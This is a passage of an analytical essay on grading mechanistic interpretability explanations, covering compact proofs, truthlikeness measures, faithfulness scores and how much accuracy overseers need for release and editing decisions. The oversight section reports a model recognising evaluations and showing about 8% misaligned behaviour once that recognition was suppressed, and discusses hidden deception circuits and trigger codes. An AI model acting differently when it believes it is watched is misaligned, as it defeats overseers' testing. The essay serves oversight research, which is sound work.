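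The guarantee also applies only to the chosen mix of interventions. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, Asiaee removed half the units in one layer and swapped some of the remaining activity between images. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the reduced network agreed with the original 99% of the time. At 50%, the best of the reduced networks agreed only 69% of the time.

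Asiaee says that the method can't establish whether a score captures the real mechanism. More experiments of the same kind reduce sampling error, but they can't distinguish two explanations that agree on all such experiments. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare this to telling a magnetized iron filing from an ordinary one. No amount of looking at them or weighing them will reveal the difference, but a magnet reveals it at once. They argue that researchers should state which explanations their evidence can't tell apart.

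This sets a minimum for the expected number of errors. Suppose two equally probable mechanisms differ on two of our three claims, and no available experiment can distinguish them. Then the expected number of errors is at least one for any explanation, however large the sample.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Testing a network on a sample of inputs can miss rare failures, whereas a proof covers every input in its scope. We can prove how accurate a small network is by running it on every possible input, but this takes too long for larger networks and requires no understanding of how the network works. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes using an explanation to find a shorter proof. A good explanation should let us guarantee high accuracy with much less calculation.

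Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, give a recipe that is easy to follow:

1. Build an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each input, calculate a lead that the idealized network is sure to give the right answer over every other answer.
3. Use the real network's weights to calculate the most by which its lead could fall short of that.
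4. Count the inputs for which the lead is larger than the possible shortfall. The real network must get all of these right.

If the lead is 5 logits and the shortfall is at most 3, the real network is certain to be right. If the shortfall could be as large as 6, the input counts as a failure, even though the network may well get it right. The result is therefore a lower bound on accuracy. The bound holds even if the explanation is wrong, because the third step checks the explanation against the weights, but a bad explanation gives a low bound.

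Gross and colleagues trained 151 tiny transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has a single attention head, which attends about 3.4 times as much to a number as to the number one below it, then copies what it attends to. Trying all 16.8 million inputs takes about 2⁴⁷ operations and gives the exact accuracy, which averages 99.92%. A shorter proof, which checks only sequences with at most three different numbers, takes about 2²⁵ operations and guarantees at least 95.3% accuracy. Another relies more on this explanation of the head and takes about 2²¹ operations, but guarantees only 70.2%.

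The bound falls because the proof has to allow for the worst case in whatever the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues call this "pessimal ablation". The proof in effect replaces the unexplained activity with whatever would do the most damage, while other researchers replace it with zeros or averages. The possible damage shrinks as the explanation leaves out less.

They checked this by comparing proofs of the same length. Some of their proofs assume that the head's attention depends only on how large each number is. Across the 151 models, the bounds were tighter where this assumption was closer to true. The relationship was moderate, accounting for about 41% of the variation in the clearest case.

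### What the bounds reveal about rival explanations

Wu and colleagues used lower bounds to compare explanations of networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. An earlier explanation, that each neuron responds in nearly the same way to whole families of rearrangements, gave a bound of 0% for all 100 networks. Wu and colleagues' explanation also describes how the neurons work together. It gave a bound of at least 95% for 45 of the networks, and computing the bound took about a third of the time needed to try every input.

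For roughly half the networks, the new explanation also gave a bound of 0%. The researchers looked inside these networks and found that many did depart from the explanation, so the method had exposed gaps they had missed. Interventions had been less informative. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions that earlier researchers had used to test the older explanation, but on a network where that explanation couldn't be true, and the effects were in the same direction as before.

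However, a bound of 0% isn't strong evidence against an explanation. The older explanation was right about the individual neurons, and Wu and colleagues say that they may have been too pessimistic when they turned it into a proof. Popper's definition had a similar fault, since it didn't count the truths in a false theory in that theory's favor. A high bound is good evidence for an explanation, but bounds are a poor way to rank explanations that are only partly right.

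### How far proofs have scaled

The transformers that Gross and colleagues studied have no MLP layers. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extended the approach to a network with an MLP layer, whose neurons approximate an integral by adding the areas of rectangles. This was still a toy network, and the proof had to be worked out by hand.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to produce proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a single set of features trained to reconstruct the activations at many layers. On a 33-million-weight model that writes children's stories, this gives informative bounds for individual MLP layers but not for the whole model. The difficulty is that errors build up:

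error after a layer ≤ *K* × (error before the layer) + new error

*K* is the most that a layer can magnify a difference. If *K* is 2 for every layer and each layer adds an error of 1, the bound after 12 layers is 4,095. The real errors may largely cancel out, but we can't assume this in a proof without explaining why they cancel. Gross and colleagues met the same problem in a one-layer network and suspect that often no short explanation exists.

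Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, altered a model the size of GPT-2 so that an automatic solver could check exact claims about it. He removed its normalization steps, replaced some attention heads with short programs, and adjusted how the model reads the programs' outputs. The solver could then check how a circuit with only three connections closes quotation marks. On a very similar task with brackets, the circuit was exact only when it included all 144 heads. The proofs are about the altered model, which is an idealization in Norton's sense, so they don't carry over to the original.

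A different kind of proof puts an upper limit on the gap between a replacement model and the layer it imitates. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) prove a limit that holds for every activation in a region meant to cover versions of a sentence with synonyms swapped in. For GPT-2, the gap grew in later layers. Retraining one layer's replacement with the proof in mind cut the guaranteed maximum by about 90%. But they could prove for only two or three of the 20 most active features that the feature would stay in the top 20 when the words changed. They attribute this partly to GPT-2 itself, which changes its predicted next token for 21% of single-word swaps. They also have to treat each layer separately, because their method can't yet follow a region of inputs through the whole model.

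### What a performance bound leaves out

Trying every input gives the tightest bound but reveals nothing about mechanism, so a tight bound is evidence for an explanation only if the proof is also short. Even then, the bound may depend partly on something other than the explanation. The proof that guaranteed 95.3%, for example, relies partly on a mathematical property that every one-layer, attention-only transformer has, whatever it has learned.

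A bound on accuracy also requires a definition of the right answer. That is easy to give when the task is to find the largest of four numbers, but nobody has a formal definition of a good reply to most of the questions people ask a language model. And a proof about a network's right answers doesn't explain its mistakes.

Even a perfect bound wouldn't settle which steps a network takes, because different algorithms, such as "*p* and *q*" and "*p* and *e*", can give the same answers on every input. Getting further requires proofs about interventions. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes work by Hadad and colleagues that comes closer to such proofs. They find circuits that provably agree with a small network over a continuous range of inputs, even when activity outside the circuit varies within set limits. But more than one circuit could meet that standard in the same network.

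## Can a truthlikeness measure grade an explanation of a network?

Nobody seems to have applied the philosophers' truthlikeness measures to the mechanism of a neural network yet, so any attempt is an illustration, with invented numbers where nobody has run the experiments.

The nearest formal work is about forecasts. *The P-T Probability Framework for Semantic Communication, Falsification, Confirmation, and Bayesian Reasoning* (2020) scores both hypotheses and weather predictions with a single information measure, which gives a correct prediction of unusual weather a higher score than a correct prediction of ordinary weather.

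The philosopher Robert Northcott's proposal suits mechanisms better. In *Verisimilitude* (2013), he calls a model approximately true if it accurately captures the strengths of the causes present in a given situation. He had argued earlier, in *Approximate truth and causal strength in science* (2004), that two errors can be about equally serious logically but differ greatly in how much they matter. Logic can't supply the weights needed to distinguish them, so he uses causal strength.

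### Building the grade

We can grade an explanation of how GPT-2 small completes the Mary-and-John sentences in six steps:

1. Fix the question and the range of inputs. Here, the question is how the model picks the right name when exactly one name repeats.
2. Fix a vocabulary and an alignment map. We use *d*, *s* and *m*, and assign each to particular heads before testing anything, since a flexible enough map could make almost any claim pass.
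3. Split the explanation into elementary causal claims.
4. Test each claim by intervention.
5. Weight the claims by how much they matter.
6. Add credit for the claims that are right, subtract it for those that are wrong, and give nothing for silence.

The third step can introduce claims that a researcher didn't mean to make. "These heads produce the behaviour" might mean only that they contribute to it, or it might also mean that nothing else does. A 2026 position paper, *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, points out that Wang and colleagues never said their circuit contained every causal path. If we read that claim into their explanation, the backup heads make the claim false and the explanation's grade falls.

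For the fourth step, the experimenter can check the effect of each stage on the next:

- For *d*, she replaces the detecting heads' activity with their activity on a sentence that repeats "Mary". The suppressing heads should switch from "John" to "Mary".
- For *s*, she replaces the suppressing heads' activity in the same way. The copying heads should now attend less to "Mary" than before.
- For *m*, she changes which name the copying heads attend to. That name's logit should rise.

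These tests check each stage because, as Méloux and colleagues showed, even perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) can hide mistakes at intermediate steps.

If each test has two possible results, guessing is right about half the time. We can then adapt the partial credit that Cevolani and Festa give to vague claims:

credit for a claim = 2 × (share of tests with the predicted result − 1/2)

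A claim that always predicts the result gets 1, one that does no better than guessing gets 0, and one that always predicts the opposite gets −1. Claims about amounts, such as "the suppressing heads account for half of the logit difference", need a different rule. *A Theory of Partial Truth for Scientific Statements* (2026) bases the degree of truth of such a claim on the gap between the asserted value and the value the evidence supports.

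A failed test doesn't always count against the claim, nor does a passed test always support it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that an observed effect may reflect the intervention procedure itself.

The weights are harder to choose. If every claim gets equal weight, a researcher could double the importance of *s* by splitting it into one claim about the suppressing heads in earlier layers and another about those in later layers. Weighting claims by causal strength avoids this if the effects add up, since the weights of the two new claims then sum to the original weight.

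But they often don't add up. Removing the main name-copying heads barely matters because the backups take over. Weights from that experiment would therefore make *m* almost irrelevant, even though the model answers by copying the name. Northcott argues that causal strength still makes sense when causes interact, but someone still has to decide whether the main heads and their backups are one cause or two. I would treat them as one here because they do the same job.

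The grade is then

grade = sum of (weight × credit) over all the claims

With equal weights and perfect tests, this gives the same ranking as the Tichý–Oddie average, so it has the same problem with some explanations that contain an "or".

### Two rival accounts of the name task

Suppose the predicted result occurs in 95% of the tests of *d*, 90% of the tests of *s* and 80% of the tests of *m*, and the causal strengths give weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The credits are then 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The percentages and weights are invented.

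One researcher asserts *d* & not-*s* & *m*. She is right about the detecting and copying heads but thinks the middle heads increase attention to the repeated name. Her colleague asserts only *m*. With these weights, her grade is

(0.2 × 0.9) − (0.5 × 0.8) + (0.3 × 0.6) = −0.04

and her colleague's is 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.18. Here is what happens if we change some of the choices:

| Choices | *d* & not-*s* & *m* | *m* |
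|---|---|---|
| Causal-strength weights | −0.04 | 0.18 |
| Equal weights | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Equal weights, errors count double | −0.03 | 0.20 |
| Causal-strength weights, wider range of inputs | 0.26 | 0.18 |

The last row shows what happens if we add sentences where both names repeat and the predicted result for *s* then occurs in only 60% of tests. The penalty for denying *s* is now much smaller, so the bolder account ranks higher.

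The score also depends on the choice of vocabulary. In the vocabulary that Miller's argument suggests (*d*, *a* and *b*), asserting *m* alone gets no credit, because *m* by itself gives no reason to think any of the three is true rather than false.

The arithmetic is trivial, and the choices made before it determine the ranking. Some of these choices can be justified. For example, someone who plans to edit the suppressing heads should give *s* a large weight, and someone who would act on a false claim but not on a missing one should make errors count double. But a researcher who made these choices after seeing the results could probably get the ranking she wanted.

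However, *d* & *s* & *m* scores higher than *d* & not-*s* & *m* under any choice of positive weights, because the two agree on *d* and *m* and the first gets more credit on *s*. When one account is at least as good as another on every claim and better on one, we can rank them without a single number.

### Faithful because it is empty

The main difference between this grade and most scores in use is that this grade gives no credit for what an explanation leaves unspecified. An explanation with no internal structure, such as "the network takes in the sentence and outputs the name", is trivially faithful. It fits every intervention experiment because it makes no prediction about what happens inside the network.

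*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) finds the same problem in explanations of individual predictions. Some are perfectly faithful, but the recipient learns nothing from them. The paper defines informativeness relative to what the recipient already knew, so the same explanation can be informative to one person and not to another.

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, measured how much content an explanation must give up to be faithful. They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers between 1 and 10, then compared it with simple causal models of the calculation. One model adds the first two numbers and then the third. A trivial model goes straight from the three numbers to the total.

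The trivial model had perfect IIA at every layer. In the early layers, models that keep the numbers separate also did well, but by layer 11 only the total remained. In the layers between, every model except the trivial one was partly right. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an IIA of, say, 70% means that the analysis is mostly right or that it is completely misleading about the network.

They respond by letting different models explain different inputs. They swap activity between pairs of inputs in both directions and record which swaps each model predicts. For each model, they then look for the largest group of inputs on which its IIA stays above a chosen threshold. They assign the largest group to its model, set those inputs aside, and repeat. The trivial model gets whatever is left. The strength of the combined explanation is

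strength = 1 − share of inputs left to the trivial model

They also trained GPT-2 small on a logic task with 64 possible inputs, such as "not ((not true) and false)". At a threshold of 100%, no single model covered more than half of the inputs, but one pair of models covered 75% and another pair covered 88%. At a threshold of 80%, every model, single or combined, covered all of them.

On this task, each candidate explains everything at 80% faithfulness, so a researcher who accepts that threshold has no basis for choosing between them. A difference appears only at stricter thresholds.

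Strength measures how many inputs an explanation covers, not how much the explanation claims about each one, so it differs from content in the philosophers' sense. A model with one intermediate step and a model with five would have the same strength if they covered the same inputs.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, use a similar method to find where an imperfect explanation works. They tested whether Gemma-2 2B tracks the position of the relevant statement when it answers questions about a list of ten statements, such as "John fills a cup with beer". When the researchers swapped activity between pairs of prompts in both directions, the model behaved as predicted for only 24% of the pairs. The explanation worked well for the first three statements and the last one, but badly for the six in the middle. A rule that keeps only those four positions raised the IIA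 to 90%.

That restriction makes the explanation more accurate, and we learn something new about the model from it, but other restrictions can make a false explanation look true. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to compute "(*p* and *q*) or *r*" and found a place in the network that seemed to store the final answer, with an IIA of about 78%. The swaps worked mainly on inputs where "*p* and *q*" was false. On those inputs the answer is *r*, which was all that this place stored. Reporting only the inputs where the swaps worked would have given a near-perfect score to the false claim that this place stored the final answer.

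Their results on Llama-3.1 8B show that a high score can be uninformative. They looked for where the model stores the language spoken in a city. The IIA was 14.3% overall, but about 98% both among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. A swap between two English-speaking cities shouldn't change the language, so a part of the network that stored nothing about language could also pass that test. Li and colleagues conclude that the part they found fails to capture language in general.

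This is why the range of inputs comes first in the six steps. If a researcher narrows the range after testing, she should report the narrower claim and lose credit for the inputs she excluded.

### Grading how alike two mechanisms are

Another way to give partial credit is to compare whole networks. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) estimate whether two networks work the same way without first explaining either one. They treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other.

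To apply it, they make variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect the behaviour. They then check whether a network's internal activity is closer to that of its own variant or to that of the other network. Two networks' activity is closer when a linear map converts one into the other with less error. The resulting score, called congruity, is 1 if the variant and the other network are each closer about half the time, as they should be when the two networks share a mechanism. It is 0 if the variant is always closer.

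The score was calibrated on six hand-written programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sort the list first, and the other two count. Congruity averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the groups. A congruity of 0.43 means the variant was closer about 79% of the time, so the score still distinguished the sorting programs from one another, but less clearly than it distinguished sorting from counting.

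Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit for the Mary-and-John task and Pythia models use another. Congruity averaged 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. A few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva can't explain why.

These are graded judgments about mechanism, which a truthlikeness measure is supposed to provide. A researcher could grade an explanation this way by building a network that follows it exactly and computing that network's congruity with the real one. But a congruity of 0.43 doesn't show which step differs or whether the difference is important.

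Sun and Toneva also define "interpretive compression" as the largest difference between any two networks that fit an explanation. It is zero if only one network fits. If the alignment map is unrestricted, every network fits the trivial explanation, so its compression is as large as possible. This is close to the philosophers' idea of content, since an explanation with low compression rules out a lot. Their theory therefore has measures of both content and likeness, but it doesn't combine them into one grade.

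### Four awkward explanations

To see where the two traditions disagree, we can give both of them four explanations that ought to cause trouble. One of these needs false details, so we add two claims to the vocabulary and stipulate that both are false:

- *g*: the detecting heads also record whether the repeated name is a man's or a woman's.
- *o*: the suppressing heads also record which object changes hands.

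Nothing later in the network is supposed to use either piece of information. With five claims, there are 32 possibilities. The explanations are:

- A lookup table that lists the model's answer to every test sentence. It doesn't mention *d*, *s*, *m*, *g* or *o*, so in this vocabulary it is as empty as a tautology.
- The vague truth "*d* or *s*".
- A detailed account with one error, *d* & not-*s* & *m*.
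- The true account padded with false detail, *d* & *s* & *m* & *g* & *o*.

The table gives three truthlikeness measures, for which lower is better, followed by the results we should expect from three interpretability scores. Niiniluoto's distance weights its two parts equally.

| Explanation | Average errors | Niiniluoto's distance | Content distance | Circuit faithfulness | Loss recovered | IIA |
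|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *d* & *s* & *m*, for comparison | 1.0 | 0.03 | 3 | high | high | high |
| Lookup table | 2.5 | 0.50 | 31 | perfect | perfect | perfect |
| Vague truth | 2.17 | 0.33 | 23 | no score | perfect | no score |
| One error | 2.0 | 0.15 | 5 | as for *d* & *s* & *m* | as for *d* & *s* & *m* | near 0 |
| Padded truth | 2.0 | 0.21 | 2 | as for *d* & *s* & *m* | as for *d* & *s* & *m* | same or higher |

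The two kinds of score differ most for the lookup table, which ranks last on all three truthlikeness measures but gets perfect interpretability scores. It names no parts of the network, so the only circuit consistent with it is the whole network. It doesn't imply that any activity can be swapped, so causal scrubbing replaces nothing. Its IIA is perfect for the same reason as the trivial model's. Researchers guard against this by also reporting a circuit's size or an explanation's strength, and the lookup table does badly on both.

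But the lookup table ranks last in the truthlikeness columns because of the vocabulary used for the basic claims. If the basic claims were the model's answers to the test sentences, the lookup table would be the whole truth, and *d* & *s* & *m* would only approximate it.

The vague truth mostly can't be tested. Two of the scores don't apply to it because it doesn't identify which heads matter or provide an algorithm to run. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* is stricter and requires an explanation to be detailed enough to reconstruct what each component does, within a chosen tolerance. "*d* or *s*" would fail this requirement, and so would describing a head as "a mathematical function", which the paper calls valid but trivial.

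The measures' results vary most for the account with one error. It names the right heads, so its circuit faithfulness is the same as the true account's. Causal scrubbing can't detect the error either, because it tests which information the suppressing heads respond to, and the account is right about that. IIA does detect it, because if the middle heads drew attention to "John" and the later heads copied the name with the most attention, the model would answer "John", but it answers "Mary".

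IIA falls almost to zero because the three claims form a chain, so one wrong claim makes the final prediction wrong. Truthlikeness measures treat the claims as a list, so the other two still count. The low IIA is right if the goal is to predict the model's answers, but it would wrongly suggest discarding an account that is still useful for finding where the model detects repetition.

The interpretability scores are least accurate for the padded truth. False detail about *g* doesn't lower the causal scrubbing score, because it only restricts the replacements to sentences whose repeated names have the same gender. It can even raise the average IIA, because the explanation predicts that swapping the gender information won't change the answer, and swapping some irrelevant activity will confirm that. The content measure also scores the padded truth too highly, ranking it above *d* & *s* & *m*.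 Averaging and Niiniluoto's distance both penalize the padding.

Weighting by causal strength would undo some of that advantage. *g* and *o* describe information that has no effect on the answer, so their weights would be zero and the padding would not lower the score. That may be acceptable to someone interested only in the answer, but an auditor who asks whether a model records people's gender would need to give *g* a weight for a reason other than causal strength.

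### The case against a single number

Some researchers doubt that any single number can grade an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, draw on four traditions in the philosophy of science to list the virtues that an explanation should have. These include:

- Accuracy: how probable the explanation makes the data that researchers already have.
- Fruitfulness: how probable it makes data they collect later.
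- Precision: how narrowly its predictions concentrate on particular results.
- Simplicity: how few entities it mentions, how short it is, or how short a program could generate it.
- Unification: how well it connects observations that would otherwise seem separate.
- Being hard to vary: small changes to the explanation make it worse, where "worse" means a lower value of log(accuracy) − complexity.

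The list separates our four explanations better than any column in the table. A lookup table is accurate but complicated, and it can't predict the answer to a new sentence. The vague truth lacks precision, and the account with one error lacks accuracy. The padded account is too easy to vary, because deleting *g* and *o* simplifies it without reducing its accuracy. A researcher who knew which virtue was missing would know what to fix. Knowing the average error wouldn't be enough, because two explanations that both average 2.0 errors need quite different repairs.

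Truthlikeness measures also ignore simplicity. In a rich enough vocabulary, a complete record of the network's computation would be the whole truth and so get a perfect grade, even though nobody could read it. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* deals with this by setting a minimum faithfulness and then choosing the least complex explanation that meets it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) asks for explanations that are faithful, legible and broad enough to apply to new examples, and notes that a faithful circuit can be too large to understand.

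Ayonrinde and Jaburi use their list to assess methods as well as individual explanations. They think circuit analysis does well on accuracy and testable predictions but poorly on unification, because researchers usually study one circuit at a time and rarely ask how circuits share parts. They consider compact proofs promising because a good proof must be both tight and short.

Explanations are hard to rank when virtues conflict. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend looking for explanations that can't be improved on one virtue without getting worse on another. This test eliminates the padded account, but it doesn't rank a short, rough explanation against a long, exact one. They also say the field has no settled measure of simplicity, so two researchers could disagree about which explanations to eliminate.

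Ayonrinde and Jaburi value these virtues because they are signs that an explanation is true, though an explanation can be simple, precise and unifying and still be wrong about the network. A truthlikeness measure is meant to quantify how close an explanation is to the truth, once we have some way of estimating that. I think this further difference makes the two views more compatible than they look.

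Ayonrinde and Jaburi use a separate notion for closeness, explanatory faithfulness, which is how well an explanation's intermediate steps match the network's at each layer. A lookup table matches only the network's outputs, so it has only behavioural faithfulness.

Explanatory faithfulness is a matter of degree, but its definition doesn't specify how to combine a good match at one layer with a bad match at another, or how to treat an explanation that makes no claims about half the layers. Philosophers try to answer these questions with truthlikeness measures. A researcher could therefore take explanatory faithfulness as the target, report the credit for each claim separately, and calculate a single grade only when comparing two explanations where neither is at least as good as the other on every claim.

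## How accurate must an explanation be before an overseer can act on it?

People responsible for the safety of an AI system have to decide whether to release, restrict, retrain or certify it. For this purpose, an error in an explanation matters only if it changes their decision.

Suppose an engineer wants to fix a fault in how GPT-2 small copies names. Editing the copying heads costs 1 unit and works if *m* is true. Retraining the model costs 20 units and works either way. Two of these explanations have one error each, but only one of them leads to an expensive mistake:

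| Explanation | Errors | What the engineer does | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *d* & *s* & *m* | 0 | edits | 1 |
| not-*d* & *s* & *m* | 1 | edits | 1 |
| *d* & *s* & not-*m* | 1 | retrains | 20 |

If the fault were in how the model detects repeated names, the error about *d* would be the harmful one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related distinction that Carl Hempel drew in 1960, between a hypothesis's value for pure research and the practical benefits of acting on it. Truthlikeness measures were designed for research, so we shouldn't expect them to track how much harm an error does when the engineer acts on the explanation.

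The engineer doesn't have to be sure of *m* either. If the edit fails, she loses 1 unit and still has to retrain. If *m* has probability *p*, trying the edit first uses 1 + 20 × (1 − *p*) units on average, which is less than the 20 units for retraining whenever *p* is above 5%. An explanation that is probably wrong can therefore be good enough to act on, as long as trying the edit takes few units compared with retraining and she can tell whether it worked.

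### The use determines the test

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls an explanation faithful, relative to a set of interventions and a tolerance, if it predicts the effects of those interventions to within the tolerance. This definition doesn't specify what the tolerance should be. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had this problem with sparse autoencoders, which are models trained to break activations down into readable features. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team recalls that newer designs recovered more of the loss, but nobody knew what a given score allowed them to do or what error they needed.

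The choice of interventions also depends on what the explanation is used for. US lenders who refuse someone credit must state their main reasons. Imagine a model that refuses anyone with high debts or missed payments, and an applicant who has both. The lender's notice mentions only the debts. If we give the model only the information about debts, it still refuses, so the notice passes a test called sufficiency. If we delete that information and keep the rest, the model still refuses, so the notice fails a test called comprehensiveness. This failure matters to the applicant, who could pay off the debts, apply again and be refused again.

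Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that these two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that evaluators must use the explanation's intended use to justify which comparisons count and how to combine them. They examined a bank's proposed procedure for choosing the reasons to give in notices, and found that the notices' purpose supported some of the procedure's choices but left others unresolved. Their paper covers explanations of which inputs mattered, but the same argument applies to circuits.

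### A release decision

Suppose an overseer has to decide whether a model may handle a certain kind of task. A hidden failure costs 10,000 units. Withholding the model costs 10 units per task, because a person has to do the work instead. Releasing the model is cheaper if

chance of failure × 10,000 < 10

so the chance of failure has to be below 0.1% per task.

The 3/*p* rule for finding rare errors in an explanation also works in reverse. If *n* independent tests show no failures, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. To lower this upper limit to 0.1%, the overseer needs about 3,000 tests without a failure. If she decides in advance to tolerate one failure, she needs about 4,700 tests.

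This calculation may be too cautious. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the 95% limit in a decision can backfire, and recommends using everything we know about the likely failure rates. Suppose the overseer initially considers every failure rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. After *n* tests without a failure, her expected rate is 1/(*n* + 2), which is below 0.1% after 999 tests. If she instead starts with a 50% chance that the model never fails, and spreads the other 50% evenly over the possible rates, her expected rate is 1/(*n* + 2)², which is below 0.1% after only 30 tests.

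A mechanistic explanation might justify that 50%. But the decision would then rest mostly on the explanation, because a model that fails one task in a hundred has a 74% chance of passing 30 tests.

Adding upper limits on separate risks can also make the total estimate too cautious. Suppose a system has ten parts, any of which could cause a failure, and each part passes 3,000 tests. The 95% upper limit on each part's failure rate is about 0.1%, so the ten limits add up to 1%, which is too high for release. But if every part really failed 0.1% of the time, the chance that all ten would pass all their tests would be about one in ten trillion. The correct 95% limit for the total is still about 0.1%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that adding limits this way can also make comparisons between risks inconsistent.

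### What 3,000 clean tests can miss

Suppose the model fails only when a task contains a particular ten-letter code. Random tests will almost never include the code, and the 0.1% limit will be correct for ordinary tasks. But anyone who knows the code can make the model fail every time.

An average failure rate is the right standard if harm adds up from task to task and nobody is choosing inputs to cause failures. If an attacker can choose the inputs, the overseer needs to know about the worst case. She also needs a much stricter standard if one failure is enough to do all the damage. Suppose that one or more failures in a million tasks would cause a total loss of 10,000 units, and that withholding the model for the whole period would cause a loss of 10. Using the model is then better than withholding it only if the failure rate per task is below one in a billion, which would take about three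 billion tests without a failure to establish.

The tests may also differ from real use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become better at recognising them as tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8% when researchers partly suppressed this recognition. Running more of the original tests would have reduced the statistical uncertainty in the estimate without correcting the error caused by this recognition.

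An average can hide a high failure rate on one kind of task, even when the tests are realistic. If 1% of the tasks are medical, 3,000 random tests include about 30 medical ones. If none of those fail, the upper limit on the failure rate for medical tasks is about 10%, or an expected loss of up to 1,000 units per task. The overseer could release the model for everything else and withhold it for medical tasks until she has tested it on about 3,000 of them.

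An explanation could fill some of these gaps by showing that the model handles tested and untested inputs in the same way. It would have to be right about that, but could be wrong about much else. Suppose that, if the explanation is wrong, the model will fail on half of the untested tasks. Release is then justified only if the explanation has less than a 0.2% chance of being wrong. Nobody has a reliable way to convert faithfulness scores or loss recovered into that probability.

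### Four decisions

Different oversight decisions need different kinds of accuracy:

| Decision | Cost of a wrong explanation | What the explanation has to get right | Guarantee needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing where to investigate | Wasted time | More than guessing would | Good results on average |
| Confirming a suspected fault | Unnecessary repairs | One causal path | One convincing demonstration |
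| Editing a model | A fault that remains, or new faults | The edited parts and everything that uses them | Good average results, plus a search for bad cases |
| Ruling out a dangerous mechanism | A dangerous release | Every part that could contain it | A limit on the worst case |

Even an unreliable method for choosing where to investigate can save a lot of time. Suppose one of a model's 1,000 features causes a fault, and checking a feature takes an hour. Checking them in random order takes about 500 hours on average. A method that puts the right feature among its top 50 only half the time reduces the average to about 275 hours.

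Confirming a fault requires more care, but only about one path through the network. If the engineer suspects that certain attention heads cause an error, she can change their activity and see whether the error disappears. She should also test the change on ordinary inputs and try the same method on a mechanism nobody believes is real, since parasite features can pass an intervention test.

Editing requires knowing what else the edited parts do. Barez and colleagues recommend high-precision methods for editing and high-recall methods for audits. Precision is the share of flagged parts that are involved in the behaviour, and recall is the share of involved parts that the method flags. ROME and MEMIT, two early methods for changing the facts stored in a model's weights, substantially damaged the model's general abilities, though newer methods have largely reduced this damage. Low recall can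 also spoil an edit, because a backup component the method missed may restore the behaviour. Engineers can test the edited model directly, so they don't have to rely on the explanation alone.

### Finding a mechanism and ruling one out

An overseer can show that a model contains a dangerous mechanism by demonstrating it on one input. She can rule out such a mechanism only by accounting for every place it could be and every input that could trigger it. An explanation that covers a small part of the network can therefore be enough to show that a dangerous mechanism exists, but it is nearly useless for showing that there is none.

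Barez and colleagues give the example of a team that examines 30% of a model's computation and reports that it found no circuit for deception. Suppose the team started with a 10% suspicion that there was one, that it was equally likely to be anywhere, and that they would certainly recognise it. Their suspicion should fall only to

(0.10 × 0.70) ÷ (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90) ≈ 7.2%

To get it below 0.1%, they would have to examine about 99.1% of the computation. Even this is optimistic, because a mechanism might be more likely to lie in the parts that are hardest to examine. Researchers also have no agreed way to measure what share of a computation they have examined. Barez and colleagues recommend that teams report exactly where they looked instead of saying that no such circuit exists.

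Some conclusions need only a partial explanation. A neuron with no outgoing connections can't affect the output, and we can establish this without understanding the rest of the network. Compact proofs can likewise rule out some failures while leaving much of the mechanism unexplained. These arguments work when a network's structure makes something impossible, and such a structure is much harder to find for a behaviour as loosely defined as deception.

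One commenter on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and discard the rest, along with anything dangerous in it. Another commenter replied that the best explanations so far account for perhaps 20–50% of the tiny parts of models they try to explain. The post's author added that features might carry information their descriptions leave out, so the part that seems understood could still contain something dangerous. The idea is sound in principle, but the model would also have to be able to do its useful work without the discarded part.

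### When is a better explanation worth its cost?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theorem about the value of evidence, which it names after Frank Ramsey and I. J. Good. If someone always chooses the option with the highest expected value, evidence that takes no resources to gather can never lower the expected value of her choice, and it raises it only if some possible result would change what she does. If gathering the evidence does take resources, it has to be worth more than those resources.

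Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 0.2% chance that a model has a hidden fault that will cause a failure, with the same costs as before. Releasing it has an expected cost of 20 units, so she withholds it for 10. She could first commission a study of the model's internals. The study never raises a false alarm, but it may miss the fault:

| Share of faults the study catches | Her choice if it finds nothing | Expected cost | Value of the study |
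|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | withhold | 10.0 | 0 |
| 60% | release | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | release | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| 100% | release | 0.0 | 10.0 |

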